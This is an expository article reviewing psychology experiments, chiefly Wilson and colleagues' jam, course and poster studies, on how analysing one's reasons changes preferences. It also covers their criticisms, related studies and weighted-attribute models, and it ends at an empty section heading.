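# How being asked to justify a preference changes the preference

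## Preferences and the different ways of asking for reasons

People who have to say why they like something sometimes come to like something else. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1980s, mostly by asking students to give reasons for their opinions of things such as jams, college courses and posters. This work is part of a larger literature on how asking about a preference in different ways changes the answer. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers train systems on people's judgments and sometimes require a written explanation for each one.

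*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a woman shopping for an art poster to hang over her mantel. Before choosing, she asks herself why she likes or dislikes each one. Putting her reasons into words draws her attention to features that had counted for little in her first impression, and she may well buy a different poster from the one she would otherwise have chosen.

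The claim is that being asked for reasons changes her ranking itself, not only her report of it. She puts a different poster first than she would have without the question, and she would be sincere in either case. Wilson and colleagues accept that people often find reasons for what they already like, in which case the ranking doesn't change.

### Preferences, attributes and weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that someone values one thing more than another. Experimenters need something observable, so they use the ranking of options shown by a person's choices or liking ratings. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, which would make every changed choice a changed preference. Most economists and psychologists still use the word for something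 mental, so they treat a choice as evidence of a preference, and that evidence can be misleading.

An attribute is a feature of an option, such as the colours of a poster or the salary in a job offer. Its attribute weight is how much that feature counts in the person's overall evaluation. Multiattribute decision theory, the standard formal treatment, adds the attributes up:

U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

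Here vᵢ(x) is how good option x is on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Giving reasons can reverse a preference by changing only the weights, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a person rates a Monet print 8 for atmosphere and 2 for humour, and a poster of a cat with a funny caption 3 and 9. With weights of 0.7 on atmosphere and 0.3 on humour, the Monet wins by 6.2 to 4.8. If humour is easier to talk about, and a request for reasons moves the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the cat wins by 6.6 to 4.4, even though her ratings of both posters are unchanged.

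The formula doesn't specify where the weights come from. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions have no "master list" to consult. Instead, they form a preference when asked, which psychologists call a constructed preference. This contradicts the classical view that people have a stable order of preferences and consult it to answer.

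Slovic's main evidence comes from pairs of questions that should produce the same ranking but don't. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Players chose the two about equally often. When they named a selling price for each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of the players who had just chosen the safer bet. Slovic argues that people give an attribute more weight when it matches the form of the answer, so a question about price makes them give more weight to the sums of money. Neither question asked for reasons, so reasons are only one of several things that can change these weights.

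The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has criticized the constructive view, in a debate to which *The Synthesis of Preference* contributes. He argued that some preferences are inherent, and that many demonstrations of construction could stem from the experimenters' methods combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values. Part of the disagreement is over the word "constructed". Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, point out that it can mean that a preference varies with context, which is true of all preferences, or that a person calculates the preference while deciding, which happens to different degrees depending on the person's goals, mental limits and experience. A preference retrieved from memory should be steadier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the usual signs of such a preference. The person gives the same answer over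 time and under equivalent wordings, and the preference predicts what they actually do and fits their related attitudes.

The contrast affects what it can mean to say that a request changes a preference. If the woman in the poster shop already has a settled ranking, the request for reasons can distort it, and her later ranking can be compared with the earlier one. If she forms her ranking in the shop, she has no earlier one to distort, and the request helps shape the ranking she forms. Wilson and colleagues take a position between these two. They assume that people have a habitual way of weighting attributes in a given domain, which they often can't describe, and that analysing reasons temporarily displaces this habit.

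### Five requests

"Asking for reasons" covers several different instructions, which researchers and critics easily run together. The instructions in the table are illustrations.

| Request | Example of an instruction | What the person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | "While you choose, say whatever passes through your mind." | Thoughts that are already there |
| Attending to feelings | "Look at each poster and notice how it makes you feel." | Attention to a reaction, with no explanation of it |
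| Analysing reasons | "Before you choose, write down why you like or dislike each poster." | Grounds for a ranking that is still open |
| Expecting to justify a choice | "Choose a poster. You will then defend your choice to the group." | A choice that will stand up in front of others |
| Explaining a choice already made | "You took the Monet. Why?" | An account of something past |

In the poster example, people are asked to analyse their reasons, which requires no audience. Accountability, the psychologists' term for expecting to have to justify oneself, does require an audience, but it can affect a choice before anyone has explained anything. An explanation given after a choice cannot have influenced that choice, though it may influence the next one. In experiments on choice blindness, people even explain choices they did not make. Practical settings mix these requests. When annotators,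 the people who judge AI outputs, have to write a rationale next to each verdict, they may be analysing their reasons, justifying themselves to a supervisor or explaining a verdict they have already reached, depending on which box comes first on the form and who will read the rationale.

### Thinking aloud compared with explaining

The best evidence that these distinctions matter comes from problem solving. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) examines when researchers can trust what people say about their own thinking, and offers a theory of when talking disturbs that thinking. In its model, people who think aloud voice the contents of short-term memory, the few items they are attending to at that moment. If the items are already in words (Level 1), speaking should change nothing. If the items are in another form, such as images, and need translation into words (Level 2),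 speaking should slow the person down but leave the course of the thinking largely unchanged. A request for reasons falls under Level 3, where the person has to select, infer or generate something, and this extra material can change the course of the thinking.

The studies they collected fit this pattern quite well. Karpf (1973) had 40 people think aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and had 20 matched people work in silence. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the talkers took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player shifts disks between pegs, and made some players state a reason for every move. Those players needed fewer moves and also did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey (1971) then had some players give their reasons silently and found the same benefit, so it came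 from thinking of the reasons rather than saying them aloud. The effect of analysing reasons should therefore persist even when nobody hears or reads them.

A later meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies. Double and Birney (2019) summarise its findings in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. Instructions that only had people voice their current thoughts did not alter performance, while instructions that demanded more, such as explanations, improved it. Double and Birney also note an exception that nobody has explained well: on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on average.

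The largest think-aloud experiment so far leaves a little more doubt about whether thinking aloud affects performance. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while they played an arithmetic game and 60 people play it without that instruction. On the same problems, the talkers succeeded in 49% of trials and the others in 53% (p = 0.067), and the talkers took an average of 125.1 seconds against 117.7. The relative difficulty of the problems did not differ detectably between the conditions. The comparison involves fewer people than the totals suggest, because the control group worked on only three of the twenty problem sets, and at most 96 of the talkers had those sets. A four-point gap that narrowly misses significance is weak evidence that no gap exists. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds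 and Eye Tracking*, argue that only an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, can support a claim of no effect. In their own study of learners of English, thinking aloud did not affect comprehension and slightly improved recognition of new words.

It is fair to say that thinking aloud barely alters performance, though "never alters it" would be too strong. These tasks have right answers, and explaining tended to help people find them, but choosing a poster has no right answer in that sense. The same mechanism applies to preferences, since being asked for reasons leads people to consider things they would otherwise not have attended to. The puzzle results don't show whether considering those things improves a preference.

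### How experimenters measure the effect

Nobody can observe how the woman in the shop would have ranked her options if she had not been asked the question. Experimenters instead randomly assign people either to analyse their reasons or to join a control group that spends a similar length of time on something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in taste, mood and knowledge, so a difference in their rankings beyond what chance would produce must come from the task.

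The poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows why the choice of control task matters. Its 43 participants sat in front of the same five posters and filled in a questionnaire. One version asked why they liked or disliked each poster. The control version asked why they had picked their major, why they had come to the University of Virginia, and what career they planned. Control participants therefore also wrote, reflected on themselves and gave reasons, but not about posters. The experimenter told the reasons group that nobody would collect their answers, and later dropped the questionnaire into a trash can. Participants then rated the posters anonymously and, while alone in the room, chose one to take home. These precautions were meant to keep accountability from affecting an experiment on analysing reasons.

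The reasons group also spent more time thinking about the posters, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of giving reasons from that of dwelling on the options. An extra group in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) helps separate the two. Some students analysed their reasons for preferring certain college courses, while others evaluated every attribute of every course.

Since a preference is comparative, the quantity to measure is a difference between gaps. Let A and H be a group's average ratings of the art posters and the humorous posters, with R for the reasons group and C for the control group:

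effect = (A_R − H_R) − (A_C − H_C)

If writing down reasons only made people harsher about everything, A and H would fall by the same amount and the effect would be zero. A nonzero effect means that people's opinion of one kind of poster has changed relative to the other.

Comparing the same people's preferences before and after they give reasons is a weaker test without a control group, because preferences shift even when nobody asks for reasons. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) had 80 students rate the desirability and importance of job features such as salary and commute, choose between two job offers, then rate the features again. Although nobody asked them for reasons, the students came to rate the features of the job they chose more favourably than at the start, and those of the other job less favourably. In a second experiment,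 the shift began before the students committed to a choice, though this was clear for only one of the two jobs. An experimenter who had asked for reasons between the two ratings might have attributed the shift to that request.

The result of a second measurement also depends on when it takes place. In later experiments, Simon and colleagues (2008) found that shifts of this sort had disappeared after a week, and in one case within fifteen minutes. Over longer periods, people may simply answer differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time.

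Asking people whether their preference has changed is not a reliable way to find out either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to, and moved towards the essay's position. When asked to recall the opinion they had given a week earlier, they reported their new one.

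### Inaccurate reasons and changed preferences

The claim that people's stated reasons can be inaccurate is often made together with the claim that stating reasons changes the preference. Nisbett and Wilson argued for the first claim. In their view, people often cannot tell what influenced their judgments and instead rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a response. These explanations are accurate when the real influence happens to be noticeable and plausible.

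Whether a stated reason is accurate and whether giving it changes the preference are separate questions. A man may say that he bought a Monet print for its colours when in fact it reminded him of a childhood holiday, and still like the print as much as before. Someone else may correctly name the caption as one thing she likes about the cat poster, but give it more weight after dwelling on it and so change her ranking. The two questions also need different tests. To check accuracy, a researcher must find out what really influenced the judgment, for instance by varying a possible influence, and compare that with what people say. To detect a change in preference, the researcher only needs to compare the rankings of people who gave reasons with those of people who did not, and can ignore the reasons themselves.

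## The jam, course and poster experiments

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can make a preference worse comes from three experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and several co-authors. Each compared students who analysed their reasons with students who did not. In the jam and course experiments, Wilson and Schooler checked the students' preferences against expert opinion. In the poster experiment, the standard was how satisfied the students were with their own choice some weeks later.

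### Strawberry jams

In 1985 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* ranked 45 strawberry jams. Seven trained tasters scored every jam on 16 sensory characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, and their average scores determined the ranking. Wilson and Schooler bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, and had 49 college students taste all five.

Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. The students came one at a time and had not eaten for three hours. An experimenter told them that the study compared jam on crackers with jam on spoons, and that they would be using spoons. Before tasting, students in the reasons group also read instructions to analyse why they felt as they did about each jam. They tasted a teaspoon of each of the five jams and then listed what they liked or disliked about each one. The control students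 tasted the same jams and then listed their reasons for choosing their major.

The experimenter told the reasons group that the list was only for organising their thoughts, then threw it away. A second experimenter, who did not know which group a student was in, handed out a form for rating each jam from 1 to 9. Students filled it in alone and slid it into a covered box.

Wilson and Schooler measured agreement separately for each student, by correlating the student's ratings with the experts' ranking. For five jams without ties, the rank correlation is

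ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)/20

where each d is the difference between the student's rank and the experts' rank for one jam. A student who ranks the jams exactly as the experts did scores 1, and one who swaps two neighbouring jams scores 0.9. The reverse order scores −1, and random orders average zero.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that the average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 in the reasons group. The difference was statistically significant, and the average in the reasons group was not reliably different from zero. Giving reasons therefore left students' ratings almost unrelated to the experts' ranking. If it had led them to prefer the worse jams, the correlation would have been negative.

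A correlation over five jams is a noisy measure. Someone who rated the jams at random would score 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time. Random scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their average over 24 or 25 students has a standard error of about 0.1. If the groups were about equal in size and real students' scores varied as much as random ones, the difference of 0.44 has a rough 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.72. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the observed difference.

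### College courses

In the other experiment that Wilson and Schooler reported in 1991, 243 students considered which college courses to take. One group analysed its reasons, another evaluated every attribute of every course, and a third served as the control. Wilson and Schooler used student evaluations of the courses as expert opinion. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did.

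Wilson and Schooler explain the two results differently. In their view, analysing reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are poor guides to the decision, and they then choose by those criteria. Evaluating every attribute, they think, makes people's judgments more moderate, so that they distinguish less between courses. For example, a hypothetical student who goes by her overall impression might give one course a 9 and another a 3. If she scores each on the teacher, the reading, the timetable and a dozen other things, she will find strengths and weaknesses in both and may end up with 6.5 and 5.5, which are close enough for a small misjudgment to reverse the order.

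Evaluating every attribute of the courses made students dwell on the options without asking them for reasons, and it also lowered their agreement with experts. Lower agreement therefore does not show that someone has been giving reasons. The range of ratings is better evidence that giving reasons has a separate effect. Students who analysed their reasons used as wide a range as the control group, whereas students who evaluated every attribute gave ratings closer to the middle.

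The jam and course experiments both use expert opinion as the standard for a good preference, which Wilson and colleagues acknowledge is open to question. A student who prefers a different jam from the experts is not obviously mistaken. The researchers designed the poster experiment so that participants would judge the quality of their own choices.

### Posters

Forty-three female undergraduates volunteered for a study called "Posters" in return for course credit or $5. Wilson and colleagues recruited only women because more women were available and because men and women might have preferred different posters. Two of the five posters were art prints, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, which had scored well in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had scored much lower. One was a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon, and the other two were captioned photographs of cats.

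Women in the reasons group had half a page to write about each poster. Both groups then rated all five posters from 1 (dislike very much) to 9 (like very much). The table gives their average ratings and the share of each group that later took each poster home.

| Poster | Rating, control | Rating, reasons | Took it, control | Took it, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
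| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Both art posters scored lower in the reasons group, and all three humorous posters scored higher. Averaging the posters of each kind and comparing the gaps between them gives

effect = (6.05 − 5.46) − (7.05 − 3.88) ≈ −2.6

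so the lead of the art posters shrank by 2.6 points on a nine-point scale (p < 0.01). The figure is approximate, because the manufacturer discontinued the first set of humorous posters and the ratings of the replacements leave out the first four women in each group. The reasons group as a whole still rated the art posters slightly higher. Most of the change came from women who had taken few art courses.

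After the ratings, the experimenter told each participant that the study was over and, as a surprise, offered her a free poster of her choice. The copies were rolled up in bins with only their blank sides showing, so the experimenter could not tell on returning which poster she had taken. The researchers worked that out later by counting the posters left in the bins.

In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took an art poster. In the reasons group, 14 of 22 did (64%). The gap is 32 percentage points, and its standard error is

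SE = √(0.952 × 0.048/21 + 0.636 × 0.364/22) ≈ 0.113

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 10 to 54 points. This formula works poorly when a proportion is close to 100%, as it is here. Newcombe's method handles such cases better and gives a similar interval of 7 to 53 points. The rough interval would have included zero if just two more women in the control group had taken a humorous poster.

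At the end of the semester a different experimenter, who did not know which group each woman had been in, telephoned 40 of the 43. For most of them, this was about 25 days after the experiment. The caller asked five questions:

- whether the woman still had the poster, which she proved by reading out the manufacturer's name from the bottom
- whether she had hung it on a wall
- whether she planned to keep it when she left for the summer
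- how much she liked it now, on a 10-point scale
- how much money it would take to buy it from her

Wilson and colleagues converted each answer to a standard score, the number of standard deviations it lay above or below the average of all participants. The control group averaged 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26 (p = 0.02). Estimated from the published test statistic, the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations of the combined scores, with a rough 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.4. This is larger than the 0.52 gap between the averages because combining several answers evens out some of the variation between people. The eight women who had seen the discontinued posters took part a semester earlier and waited an average of 188 days for the call, but leaving them out hardly changed the result.

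The women's lists of reasons help explain why the humorous posters gained. A research assistant divided the lists into separate reasons and sorted them into categories. A second coder, who checked a sample, agreed with 94% of the divisions and 83% of the categories. The women gave an average of 2.85 reasons per poster. About 54% concerned aspects of a poster's content other than colour, 20% its colours, 22% feelings or memories, and 3% the artist. For the humorous posters, they gave about twice as many reasons for liking as for disliking (1.95 against 0.92 per poster). For the art posters, the averages were 1.59 and 1.20, a difference that was not significant.

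The control group's ratings show that women like these normally much prefer the art posters, so the reasons that women in the reasons group wrote probably did not reflect their first reactions accurately. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the good points of the humorous posters were easier to put into words. They also had an assistant judge how much liking each woman's reasons expressed, and these judgments correlated 0.93, on average, with her ratings and 0.58 with her choice of poster. But the evidence for a conflict between reasons and first reactions is indirect, because nobody recorded what the women in the reasons group thought of the posters before they started writing.

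### Other explanations for the lower satisfaction

Wilson and colleagues predicted that women in the reasons group would be pleased with their posters at first but lose enthusiasm as their usual way of judging pictures returned. They also tested two other possible causes of the lower satisfaction.

The ratings give little support to the idea that writing about the posters made the women like all of them less, and that this lower liking lasted until the telephone call. The two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly, and the reasons group rated the posters they went on to choose slightly higher, at an average of 8.4 against 7.9. When Wilson and colleagues adjusted the satisfaction scores for these earlier ratings, the difference between the groups remained (p < 0.01).

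Wilson and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons had blurred the women's preferences, since a woman who rates all the posters about the same may take one home without much conviction and soon tire of it. They subtracted each woman's lowest rating from her highest, and this range did not differ significantly between the two groups. Their earlier studies had also found that people who analyse reasons are no less confident in their preferences. The gap between the group averages could have shrunk because the women disagreed more with one another, rather than because each woman's preferences blurred. The ratings of the Monet did vary more in the reasons group, with a standard deviation of 2.84 against 1.66.

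The test of the range is less convincing than the test of initial liking, because a non-significant difference among 43 people doesn't rule out a moderate real difference.

Splitting the satisfaction scores by the kind of poster each woman took reveals a harder problem for their explanation. In the reasons group, the six women with humorous posters averaged −0.45, the lowest of any combination, as predicted. But the 14 with art posters averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the 19 control women who took the same kind. Wilson and colleagues say they had no reason to expect dissatisfaction among women who still chose an art poster, yet these women account for about half of the overall gap in satisfaction. Some of them may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, or analysing reasons may reduce satisfaction even without changing the choice.

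The split is inconclusive because the women chose their own posters. Those who took a humorous poster may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later satisfaction. Only one woman in the control group took a humorous poster, so her score of −0.17 is very little evidence of how satisfied people usually remain with such posters. Humorous posters may lose their appeal within weeks whether or not their owners gave reasons for choosing them. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and the tiny group, and say that their explanation needs more direct tests.

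Neither problem affects the main comparison between everyone who gave reasons and everyone who did not, because people were assigned to those groups at random. People also tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, which should have made any fall in satisfaction smaller. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that analysing reasons lowered later satisfaction in this small sample, and weaker evidence about why.

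### Criticisms of the jam experiment

Newell and Shanks argue in The MIT Press Reader that the jam experiment has gained "folkloric status" as proof that too much thinking is bad. Wilson and Schooler's original conclusion was more modest: "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making."

One possibility is a demand effect, in which participants behave as they think the experimenter expects. The liking students expressed in their reasons matched their ratings of the jams very closely. Newell and Shanks suggest that students may have expected the researchers to check their reasons against their ratings, and tried to make the two agree. A student who had written that a jam was too tart might then have rated it low only to appear consistent.

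The discarded sheets, the anonymous ratings and the second experimenter made it less likely that students adjusted their ratings to look consistent to others. Some may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes, which privacy can't prevent. But pressure to be consistent can explain only why ratings followed reasons, not why the reasons led students away from the experts' ranking. It also explains the poster results poorly, since women who had adjusted their ratings to fit their notes would have had little reason to take a humorous poster home when nobody was watching.

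The delay between tasting and explaining is the more serious criticism. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinion of any. By then they might have forgotten how the first jam tasted, or confused it with a later one, and so written about whatever was easiest to remember and describe. The control students also waited before rating the jams, so the delay alone cannot explain the difference, but they did not have to reconstruct each taste to write about it.

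A footnote in the original paper lends this some support. In an early version of the experiment, five participants gave their reasons for each jam immediately after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts' ranking. Newell and Shanks call this result suggestive but note that five people are too few for a firm conclusion. By the same rough calculation as before, an average over five people has a 95% margin of error of more than ±0.4, about as large as the effect in the main experiment.

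The women in the poster experiment could look at the posters while writing about them, so delay was not a problem, but their preferences still changed. Memory may therefore have enlarged the effect in the jam experiment, but it cannot be the only reason that explaining a preference changes it.

In their review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) cite the 1991 experiments among studies in which the conditions for deliberating may have been poor. People who think under bad conditions can be expected to choose badly, so such results are weak evidence about deliberation in general. Newell and Shanks also propose that people who analyse their reasons may take in information they had not considered before, and change their minds because of it. In a commentary on the review, *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann replies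 that they offer no evidence that this happens. He also finds it unclear why people would later be less satisfied with a choice if new information had genuinely changed their opinion.

Uhlmann's reply counts somewhat against the idea that the new preference is simply better informed, but less so if the new information loses its influence over time. A woman might notice a clever detail in a cartoon, choose the poster because of it, and stop noticing the detail after the poster has been on her wall for a week. Wilson and colleagues propose a similar sequence, so the two sides disagree more about whether the woman knew why she liked the poster than about what happens.

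### Replications and related studies

Searches found no direct replications of the jam or poster experiments, even among preregistered studies and student projects. The jam experiment is a standard teaching example, and Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel re-enact it in a video that ends with the claim that thinking too much "does impair decision-making", but they report no new data. The lack of replications matters because small experiments tend to overestimate effects. With about 25 students per group, a difference in average correlation has to exceed roughly 0.28 to reach significance. If the true difference were 0.2, any significant result would overestimate it.

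Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, modified the course experiment and asked students how likely they were to take college courses, based on written descriptions. Students who reflected on how they were deciding processed less of the information than the control group, and generally distinguished less between important and unimportant details. They also indicated that they had not weighted the information as they should have, so they are unlikely to have deliberately adopted a better strategy. These findings support the claim that introspection disturbs how people use information, but they concern the process of deciding, so they don't confirm that the resulting choices agree less with expert opinion.

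Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, tested whether thinking of reasons makes preferences less stable. In their first experiment, 32 students rated Chinese characters for attractiveness and rated eight of them again about 50 minutes later. Half were told to think hard and find clear reasons for each rating, and the other half were told to go by their first impression. On a 50-point scale, the students who deliberated changed their ratings by an average of 7.85 points, compared with 5.83 for the others (p = 0.05). They spent less than five seconds on each character, a much lighter task than writing half a page about a poster.

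Their second experiment comes closest to repeating the comparison with experts. The 73 participants rated four paintings from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and four from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Those who deliberated were again less consistent (p = 0.05). On average, they rated the New York paintings 1.6 points above the Boston ones, compared with 3.3 points for those who went by first impressions. This difference is in the same direction as in the jam experiment, but the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of either kind of painting. Although more people took part than in the jam experiment, the result neither confirms nor rules out that deliberating reduces agreement with experts.

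A third experiment, in which 60 students rated jellybeans, suggests that the difference in consistency arose because deliberating made ratings less stable, not because trusting a first impression made them steadier. Over about 40 minutes, ratings shifted by an average of 4.72 points among students who deliberated, compared with 3.19 among those who went by their first impression and 3.44 among those with no special instructions. The last two groups did not differ reliably.

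*On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (Dijksterhuis and van Olden, 2006) compared how satisfied people were later with a poster they had chosen after careful thought, at once, or after doing something distracting. The distracted group was the most satisfied. According to a summary in Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), people in what appears to be the immediate-choice group were no more satisfied than those who had thought carefully. Thinking carefully is not the same as listing reasons, so this result doesn't contradict the poster experiment of 1993. But the control group in that experiment filled in a questionnaire about their studies before choosing, which may have distracted them. Their greater satisfaction could then partly reflect a benefit of distraction.

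Later research makes it doubtful that distraction improves choices. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by another Dutch team in which almost 400 people chose between options after distraction, after deliberation or immediately. On average, about 60% picked the best option, and distraction gave no advantage under any of the conditions tested. A meta-analysis also showed that the earlier evidence for distraction came from fairly small studies. The women in the poster experiment's control group are therefore unlikely to have chosen better merely because their questionnaire distracted them. There is similar reason for caution about the jam and poster results, which also come from small samples and have not been tested in an experiment as large as the Dutch one.

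## Why attributes that are easy to put into words gain weight

In the poster experiment, writing down reasons moved women towards the humorous posters. Wilson and colleagues explain the change by the way reasons come to mind. In their example, someone looks at a Monet painting of a haystack and likes it. If she has to say why, she may not be able to identify what caused her reaction, so she thinks of reasons that are accessible in memory and sound plausible. She might most easily think that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. These thoughts imply a lower opinion of the painting, which she then adopts, at least for a while.

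Her remarks may all be true, since she may really find some of the colours unpleasant. But she lists features because they are easy to think of and name, so the list is a biased sample of what she responds to. The colours and the subject then count for more in her evaluation than they did at first, and the atmosphere, which she can't describe, counts for less. If she takes the picture home, the features she listed will probably stop standing out after a few weeks, and she will go back to weighing everything as she usually does.

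Researchers have tested some of these steps more directly than others.

| Step | Have researchers measured it? |
|---|---|
| Accessible and plausible reasons come to mind first | Only in part. Wilson and colleagues inferred from the women's lists which features were easy to state. |
| The reasons imply an opinion | Yes. An assistant read the lists and judged how much liking they expressed. |
| The person adopts that opinion | Yes, but as a correlation. The assistant's judgments closely matched the women's own ratings. |
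| Some attributes gain weight and others lose it | Yes, but with faces and stories, not with posters or jams. |
| The usual weights return later | Only indirectly, through lower satisfaction some weeks afterwards. |

The reasons and ratings could also match because a woman first came to like a poster and then wrote favourable things about it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by influencing which reasons people think of. Wilson and colleagues, citing Salancik (1974) and Seligman, Fazio and Zanna (1980), say that attitudes are more likely to change when a contrary reason is salient.

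The researchers also cite their earlier studies as evidence that the usual weights return. In those studies, the attitudes people reported after analysing their reasons poorly predicted their later behaviour. People had a chance to evaluate the object again before they acted, so a return of the old weights would explain the mismatch. But the same mismatch would appear if giving reasons had only made the reported attitudes noisier.

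### How far the weights have to move

The invented example of the Monet print and the captioned cat poster can also show how large a shift it takes to reverse a ranking. The print scores 8 for atmosphere and 2 for humour, and the cat poster 3 and 9. If w is the weight on atmosphere and 1 − w the weight on humour, then

U(print) = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

U(cat) = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

and the print leads by 12w − 7 points. At the original weight of 0.7 the lead is 1.4 points, and it disappears at w = 7/12, or about 0.58.

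A woman who starts with a weight of 0.7 on atmosphere therefore changes her mind if giving reasons lowers that weight by a little more than 0.12. If she starts at 0.9, the same drop only cuts the print's lead from 3.8 points to about 2.4, and she still chooses it. This may be one reason why most of the women who analysed their reasons still took an art poster home.

A ranking can reverse because the scores change, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a woman writes that the water lilies look gloomy, and lowers the print's score for atmosphere from 8 to 5. With the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the print's total falls to 4.1, below the cat poster's 4.8. Researchers can't tell whether the weights or the scores changed from five posters that differ in dozens of ways. To estimate the weights, they need each person to rate many options that differ in a few known ways.

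### Weights estimated from ratings of faces

Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, used this approach. In their first study, participants rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, each with two versions, such as a straight or a crooked nose. Half of the participants thought about why they liked each face before rating it. The researchers then fitted an equation to each person's ratings:

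liking = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

Here each x records which version of a feature the face has, and each b is the number of points by which that feature raises or lowers the person's liking. The second study used 60 photographs from a college yearbook. Real faces have no preset list of features, so the researchers used multidimensional scaling, a technique that uses judgments of similarity to find the main ways in which a set of items differs. This produced six dimensions for the equation.

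People differ in which features they care about, so in *Featural processing in face preferences*, Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine (2003) ranked each person's six coefficients by size to compare the groups. They could then ask, for example, how much weight people gave to their own most important feature.

Levine and colleagues conclude that analysing reasons made people weight the features more variably and less consistently. This supports the claim that analysing reasons disturbs the weights, but it does not show a shift towards features that are easy to state. The cartoon faces were not well suited to detecting such a shift, because a feature like a crooked nose is easy to name.

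The coefficients also can't fully separate weights from scores. A large negative coefficient for a crooked nose may mean that noses matter a lot to someone, or that she finds this nose very ugly.

Greater inconsistency in the weights would affect a group differently from a shift in one direction. In the poster example, the print's lead of 12w − 7 is linear in w, so if giving reasons raised w for some women and lowered it equally for others, the average lead would stay at 1.4 points. Some choices would still change. If w varied around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 22% of the women would have a w below 0.58 and prefer the cat poster. But in the real experiment, the average lead of the art posters shrank by 2.6 points, which balanced variation in the weights would not produce.

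Unbalanced variation in the weights could shift the average preference, because a weight that starts high has more room to fall than to rise. If someone abandoned her usual weights and picked w at random between 0 and 1, it would average 0.5, and at that weight the cat poster wins by a point. Inconsistent weighting might explain much of the poster result without any special role for attributes that are easy to put into words. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to measure separately how easy each attribute is to describe, then check whether the easier ones gain more weight.

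People may also like or dislike a face as a whole, in which case any list of features leaves out what mattered most. Halberstadt and colleagues examined this in 2003, in two experiments that did not ask anyone for reasons. They looked for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, thick eyebrows might suit a round head but not an oval one. In the first experiment, 70 students rated each of 32 cartoon faces six times. In the second, 64 students rated each of 27 faces, blended from yearbook photographs, eight times.

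In both experiments, separate features predicted liking better than interactions between features did. As the students repeated the task, the feature that most influenced each of them gained influence, though this trend was only marginal for the blended photographs. The interactions did not gain influence. Liking for faces like these therefore seems to depend largely on features a person could list one at a time. The trend also shows that practice alone can change the weight a feature carries, so a study of giving reasons needs a control group that makes just as many ratings.

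### Weights in judgments of analogy

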